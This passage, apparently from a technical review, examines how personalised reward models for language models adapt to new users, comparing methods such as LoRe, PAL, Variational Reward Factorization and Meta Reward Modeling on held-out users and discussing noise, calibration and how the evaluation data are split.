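| 8 | 67.9 | 62.5 | 5.4 | 68.1 | 66.7 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 67.5 | 63.1 | 4.4 | 71.0 | 70.5 | 0.5 |

With four demonstrations, response times helped both groups about equally, so the gap did not narrow. With 16, they raised accuracy for the held-out group from 63.1% to 70.5% and almost closed the gap. This is the best evidence so far that response times help a transformer adapt to new people, because the answers and the times both come from real people.

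The experiment is small, though, and the paper does not report how many people were held out. If there were five, with 130 choices each, an accuracy of 65% would have a standard error of about 2 points even if all the choices were independent. That much error probably would not account for the 7-point improvement at 16 demonstrations, but it could easily account for the difference between gaps of 2.5 and 2.8 points.

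The features also make the participants look more alike than they are. Before the experiment, each participant rated every food from −10 to 10. The features of an option are that participant's ratings of its two foods, plus the squares and product of those ratings. Someone who loves chocolate and someone who hates it can have the same θ, because the ratings already contain their tastes. θ describes only how a person combines the two ratings, such as how much they mind the risk of getting the worse food.

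Most people presumably want the foods they rated highly, so a rule that picks the option with the higher total rating should predict many choices without any demonstrations. Sun and colleagues do not compare GPT-2 with this rule, so it is unclear how much of GPT-2's accuracy comes from adapting to the individual.

### From synthetic personas to real people

Singh and colleagues trained their model only on synthetic personas and then tested it on 50 real people. They recruited the participants through Prolific, an online platform for research studies, with equal numbers from each gender and continent to match the traits behind the personas. Participants first chose between pairs of answers, and their choices became the demonstrations. They then compared answers adapted to those choices with answers from another model, shown in random order. The study used 11 questions.

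Participants preferred the adapted answer 68.2% of the time over the original model's answer and 72.3% of the time over one from a model fine-tuned on a varied set of answers. Singh and colleagues calculated a probability of about 6 in a billion that results this good would arise by chance. Each participant made several judgements, which the test treats as independent, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

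It is harder to say whether people liked the answers because they suited them personally, since the human study did not test a version without information about the user. With synthetic personas, that version won 72.4% of comparisons, more than the adapted model won with real people. A simple control would be to show participants answers adapted to someone else's choices. This would have required little extra work, because Singh and colleagues had already computed the answers for every possible set of choices.

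The adapted model's win rate was about 14 points lower with real participants than with held-out personas. The questions were also fairly harmless, because Singh and colleagues deliberately left out any about values and focused on recommendations, such as where to travel.

### Newcomers as mixtures of learned components

Many personalised reward models describe each person as a combination of a few components. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) takes this idea from recommendation systems, which use a table with a row for each user, a column for each item and entries for how much each user likes each item. Most entries are missing, but if people's tastes vary in only a few ways, the table is low-rank, meaning that it is the product of two much smaller tables, one with the users' weights on each component and the other with the items' scores.

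There are far too many possible chatbot answers to give each one a column. Bose and colleagues instead train a network that reads an answer and produces B scores, one per component. A user's reward for the answer is

r(x, y) = w₁R₁(x, y) + … + w_B R_B(x, y),

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, and the weights w are at least zero and add up to 1. Training fits the network and the weights of all training users together. For a new user, LoRe fits only the weights, as Barreto and colleagues do.

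A mixture's reward differences, like the weighted averages in *MiCRo*, cannot leave the range set by its components. This is stricter than the span condition, which allows negative weights and weights of any size. In the earlier example with detail and warmth, suppose the two components are the centres of the training clusters, (0.5, 0) and (1.5, 0). The person at (1, 0) is an equal mixture of the two, so the model can represent them exactly. The people at (3, 0) and (−1, 0) are also within the span, but the model cannot represent them. The closest mixture to (3, 0) is (1.5, 0), so the model predicts 82% instead of 95%. The closest to (−1, 0) is (0.5, 0), so it predicts 62% instead of 27%.

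The network could learn components more extreme than anyone in training, which would let it represent new people who are also more extreme. But learning such components does not lower the training loss.

The method does give a limited guarantee. With the components fixed, finding the weights is a convex problem, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. As choices accumulate, the fit approaches the mixture whose predicted probabilities are closest, in KL divergence, to the person's true ones. This holds for any new person, including one from another population, but even the closest mixture may be far from that person's true probabilities. For new raters from the training population, Barreto and colleagues' error bound gives a stronger guarantee.

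PAL, another method of this kind, gives each user an ideal point, which is a mixture of learned prototypes, and scores an answer by its distance from that point. This can describe the earlier person who likes detail only up to a limit. But the difference between two squared distances is linear in the ideal point's coordinates, so the model amounts to a linear reward with one more feature, the squared length of the answer's vector, whose weight is the same for everyone. PReF, a third method, also combines learned reward components with weights for each user.

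### Reading choices or fitting weights

PAL, LoRe and PReF optimise a few weights for each new person and leave the network unchanged. Strictly speaking, this is not in-context adaptation, because some weights are still updated. Other methods, such as variational preference learning (VPL) and group preference optimisation (GPO), take the person's choices as input and update no parameters. In VPL, an encoder turns the choices into a short vector that the reward model takes as an extra input. In GPO, a transformer attends to the earlier choices directly.

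Variational Reward Factorization combines the two designs. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* describes an encoder that turns each labelled pair into a Gaussian, which represents a best guess about the person and its uncertainty. Multiplying the Gaussians averages these guesses, with more certain pairs counting for more. The model then compares the result with K learned Gaussians, one per reward component, and gives the nearest components the largest weights. These weights are again positive and sum to 1, so the model still represents a new person as a mixture of the learned components.

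The combined uncertainty may not reveal a person who fits none of the components, because it depends on how many pairs there are and how uncertain each one is, but not on whether they agree. Ten confident pairs that contradict each other produce a Gaussian as narrow as ten equally confident pairs that agree.

Once the language model has processed the person's choices, Variational Reward Factorization infers their weights in 0.6 milliseconds, while PAL, LoRe and PReF take between 83 and 114 milliseconds to fit them. For a million users, this step would take ten minutes with Variational Reward Factorization and about 23 to 32 hours with the other methods. A single new user would not notice a delay of a tenth of a second, so for them accuracy matters more than speed.

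The evidence conflicts on which approach is more accurate. *One Adapts to Any* reports accuracies on held-out PRISM users of 64.0% for VPL, 63.1% for LoRe and 61.4% for PAL. The order was reversed in the experiments on Variational Reward Factorization, where PAL scored 60.8%, LoRe 59.7% and VPL 58.8%. The two papers built on different language models, so the ranking seems to depend more on the implementation than on whether a method reads a user's preferences or fits parameters to them.

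### Familiar and held-out users

*One Adapts to Any* proposes Meta Reward Modeling, which falls between the two approaches. The model learns initial user weights that should improve the most after one gradient step on a new person's choices. Training also emphasizes users whose choices the model still predicts badly after that step. Unlike LoRe, Meta Reward Modeling does not require the user weights to be positive or to sum to 1.

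Both papers used PRISM and a Reddit dataset in which people compared two summaries of a post. *One Adapts to Any* used Reddit data from 40 people, with about 3,750 labelled pairs each. The researchers trained on 100 or 150 pairs from each of 20 people and gave the model 50 pairs from each of the other 20. They repeated every experiment with 20 random splits. The paper on Variational Reward Factorization also used PersonalLLM, a dataset of simulated users whose diversity the experimenter can set.

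Each method's score is more informative when compared with that of a shared model, which is a single Bradley–Terry reward model for everyone. All figures are percentages of choices predicted correctly, and the simulated users are from the most diverse setting.

| Method and data | Familiar: shared model | Familiar: personalised | Held out: shared model | Held out: personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
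| Meta Reward Modeling, PRISM | 64.3 | 64.8 | 64.2 | 64.9 |
| Meta Reward Modeling, Reddit (100 pairs) | 67.8 | 68.7 | 67.8 | 69.0 |
| Variational Reward Factorization, PRISM | 60.0 | 62.1 | 60.2 | 61.6 |
| Variational Reward Factorization, Reddit (150 pairs) | 61.5 | 63.3 | 60.4 | 62.4 |
| Variational Reward Factorization, simulated users | 90.3 | 95.6 | 90.5 | 95.1 |
| PReF, simulated users | 90.3 | 94.4 | 90.5 | 81.1 |

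For both new methods, the gap between familiar and held-out users is less than one point. PReF, by contrast, beat the shared model by 4 points on familiar users but fell 9 points below it on held-out users, who would have been better off without personalisation.

On real people, neither new method improved on the shared model by more than about two points. The choice of language model seems to matter more. The shared model in *One Adapts to Any*, which uses features from an 8-billion-parameter reward model, predicted held-out PRISM users' choices better than Variational Reward Factorization did with a 0.6-billion-parameter model. This comparison is rough because the two papers may have prepared the data differently.

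The models' predicted probabilities are weaker still. A model that always predicts 50% has a log-loss of 0.693, and lower is better. On PRISM, the shared model scored 0.686 and Variational Reward Factorization 0.635. On the Reddit data with 150 pairs per training user, they scored 0.728 and 0.720, both worse than always predicting 50%, because they choose the right answer more often than not but are too confident.

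Variational Reward Factorization reduces overconfidence by shrinking its predicted reward difference when its components disagree about a pair of responses. This cut the expected calibration error on PRISM from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points. Dividing all the shared model's rewards by one well-chosen constant might reduce the error by a similar amount without learning anything about individuals, but the paper compares its method only with the unadjusted model.

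### Why the gap can be so small

A shared model treats familiar and new people alike, so any gap between its results for the two groups is sampling noise. If personalisation adds half a point for familiar people, losing all of that gain for new people would open a gap of only half a point. Comparing each group's improvement over the shared model is a better test of adaptation. On PRISM, Variational Reward Factorization gained 2.1 points for familiar users and 1.4 for held-out users, so about two thirds of a small benefit carried over. *One Adapts to Any* notes that most personalised methods barely improve on the shared model.

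Meta Reward Modeling may personalise very little. On PRISM, it adapts with one step at a learning rate of 0.001. Its optimiser, Adam, changes each weight by about that amount on the first step, which would alter few predictions unless the components produce very large scores. Results with different numbers of components also suggest little personalisation. With one component, adaptation can only rescale a single reward function, which doesn't change the preferred answer unless the weight changes sign. Yet moving from one component to two improved accuracy only slightly, and adding more made no noticeable difference. Most of the method's small advantage may therefore come from a better shared reward.

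Variational Reward Factorization provides similar evidence. Its method was tested with one to nine labelled pairs from each held-out PRISM user, and its lead over PAL was largest, at 1.9 points, with only one pair. One choice reveals very little about a person, so much of that lead probably comes from what the model learned about people in general.

The model also has little data from each training user. PRISM users have about six conversations each, and *One Adapts to Any* uses half of them for testing, so the model sees roughly three conversations from each training user and about the same number from each new user. The gap between the two groups could be larger if training users supplied hundreds of choices each and the model began to specialise in them.

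Both groups may also be close to the limit set by people's own inconsistency. People who pick their preferred answer 65% of the time would repeat an earlier choice only 54.5% of the time, so asking some questions twice would show how much room for improvement is left.

Average accuracy could still hide a minority of users whose preferences the model gets wrong. In *One Adapts to Any*, Meta Reward Modeling predicted only 38% of choices correctly for the tenth of held-out PRISM users with the lowest accuracy, and 44% and 53% for the lowest fifth and half. The paper attributes low scores like these to unusual or inconsistent preferences, but luck alone could produce them. If every user had a true accuracy of 65% and ten test comparisons, a plausible number for three conversations, the lowest tenth, fifth and half would average about 37%, 44% and 53%. Splitting each user's test data in two and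 checking whether accuracy is low for the same users in both halves would show whether the model is getting their preferences wrong.

### Errors that inconsistency cannot explain

*Personalized RewardBench* avoids the problem of an unknown ceiling. It contains 2,830 questions, each from a different user, with criteria for what that user wanted in an answer. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model from Google, wrote two answers to each question, one that meets the criteria and one that deliberately doesn't. Reward models that received the criteria chose the right answer almost every time, so when models without the criteria make errors, the cause is missing knowledge of the user rather than inconsistent choices.

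Gemini 3 Flash got the best score without the criteria, 75.9%. It received no information about the user, so its score doesn't measure adaptation. Some of the score probably reflects differences in the answers' general quality. The two kinds of answer were designed to be about equally accurate and helpful, and annotators rated them roughly that way, but the rejected answers still scored up to 0.7 points lower for helpfulness on a five-point scale.

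Reward models became less accurate when given a user's history, which consisted of ten past questions with their explanations. The models had not learned to interpret this history. The researchers then trained a separate model to turn it into a list of likely criteria. With that list, the reward models recovered their earlier accuracy and often exceeded it. The history therefore contains useful information about what a person wants, but a model has to learn to extract it.

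Some of the failure also comes from how models use what they know about a user. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, used 550 conversations that 50 real users had with chatbots. Language models listed lasting facts about each user, such as "prefers bullet points", and human annotators marked which facts should affect the answer to a new question. Five language models then wrote answers using only the facts that most annotators considered relevant. In 54.6% of cases, annotators rated the personalised answer no better than a generic one.

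Models also made mistakes in the earlier steps. Annotators rejected or doubted many of the extracted facts, most often because a model had generalised too far. For example, one request for a translation led a model to conclude that the user was learning French. This error is similar to inferring a large weight from weak evidence. The share of problematic facts was 22 percentage points higher for real conversations than for synthetic ones. Annotators considered about 20% of the facts relevant to a given question, while language models selected between 40% and 60%.

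Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models to predict how annotators would rate the personalised answers. The predictions correlated at about 0.3 with the average rating of three annotators. A model that captured everything the three annotators had in common would reach roughly 0.77. This is higher than the 0.325 correlation between individual annotators' ratings because averaging removes some of their individual noise.

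However, the annotators were judging what would suit another person, the user, who might have disagreed. Singh and colleagues' participants judged answers written for them, which may be one reason that study's results were more favourable.

*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compares answers with text the user wrote. A language model generates many candidate answers, and a reward model is used to pick the one closest to the user's text. Four general-purpose reward models achieved only a small fraction of the possible improvement, and adding candidates soon stopped helping. The possible improvement is somewhat overstated, because closeness is measured by overlap in wording, and some candidate in a large pool will match the user's words by luck.

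Ma and colleagues then trained a much smaller network on the language model's internal representations of the question, the user's history and each candidate answer. It beat all four reward models on all nine datasets without fitting any parameters to individual users. The general-purpose models had not learned to match answers to a particular user, so their failure is weak evidence against in-context adaptation.

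### What a random split leaves out

When researchers assign people to training and testing at random, any taste that occurs in one group will probably occur in the other. Suppose 13 of the 1,287 PRISM users, about 1%, share an unusual preference. The chance that none of them is in the training half is about 1 in 8,000. A taste that only one of the 40 Reddit users holds is absent from training in half of the splits, but that person is then one of 20 held-out users. If the model's accuracy for that person fell by 20 points, the average across held-out users would fall by only one point. Repeating the split 20 times makes the average more precise but doesn't make the held-out users differ more from the training users.

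The food experiment may have the same limitation. Sun and colleagues call the held-out group out-of-distribution but do not say how they selected it. If they selected it at random, its members are new draws from the training population. The researchers could check where the group lies by fitting a logistic regression to each person's choices. Each participant answered at least 60 questions and θ has only five weights, so the fits would give a rough estimate of how the held-out people compare with everyone else.

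A stricter test would hold out a whole group, such as everyone who comes from one region, speaks one language or holds a particular religious or political view. PRISM recruited people in many countries and recorded their backgrounds, so its data could be split this way. The baseline would be a random split with the same numbers of training and test users. If accuracy falls further when a whole group is held out, the difference measures the accuracy lost by moving to another population.

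However, holding out a language changes more than θ. The model's features may be less accurate in that language, and the answers that people compare may differ in new ways. Either change can cause errors even when people's values are the same. Having both groups judge the same pairs in a language they share would come closer to isolating the difference in values. Fitting a logistic regression on the model's features separately for each person would show whether errors come from the features or from the inference of θ.

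Nationality may predict preferences poorly, since people within a country can differ more than the averages of two countries do. Researchers could instead estimate everyone's θ from part of their choices, hold out the people at one end of the range, and test on those people's remaining choices. This would place them outside the range of θ seen in training, as Goddard and colleagues did with artificial weight vectors. It would require far more choices per person than PRISM contains.

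Cultural differences could also lead a model to apply a newcomer's tastes in a way the person dislikes, even if it has inferred them correctly. Zhang and colleagues note that their data are in English and probably reflect mostly Western norms, and that people elsewhere may have different ideas of what is polite or intrusive.
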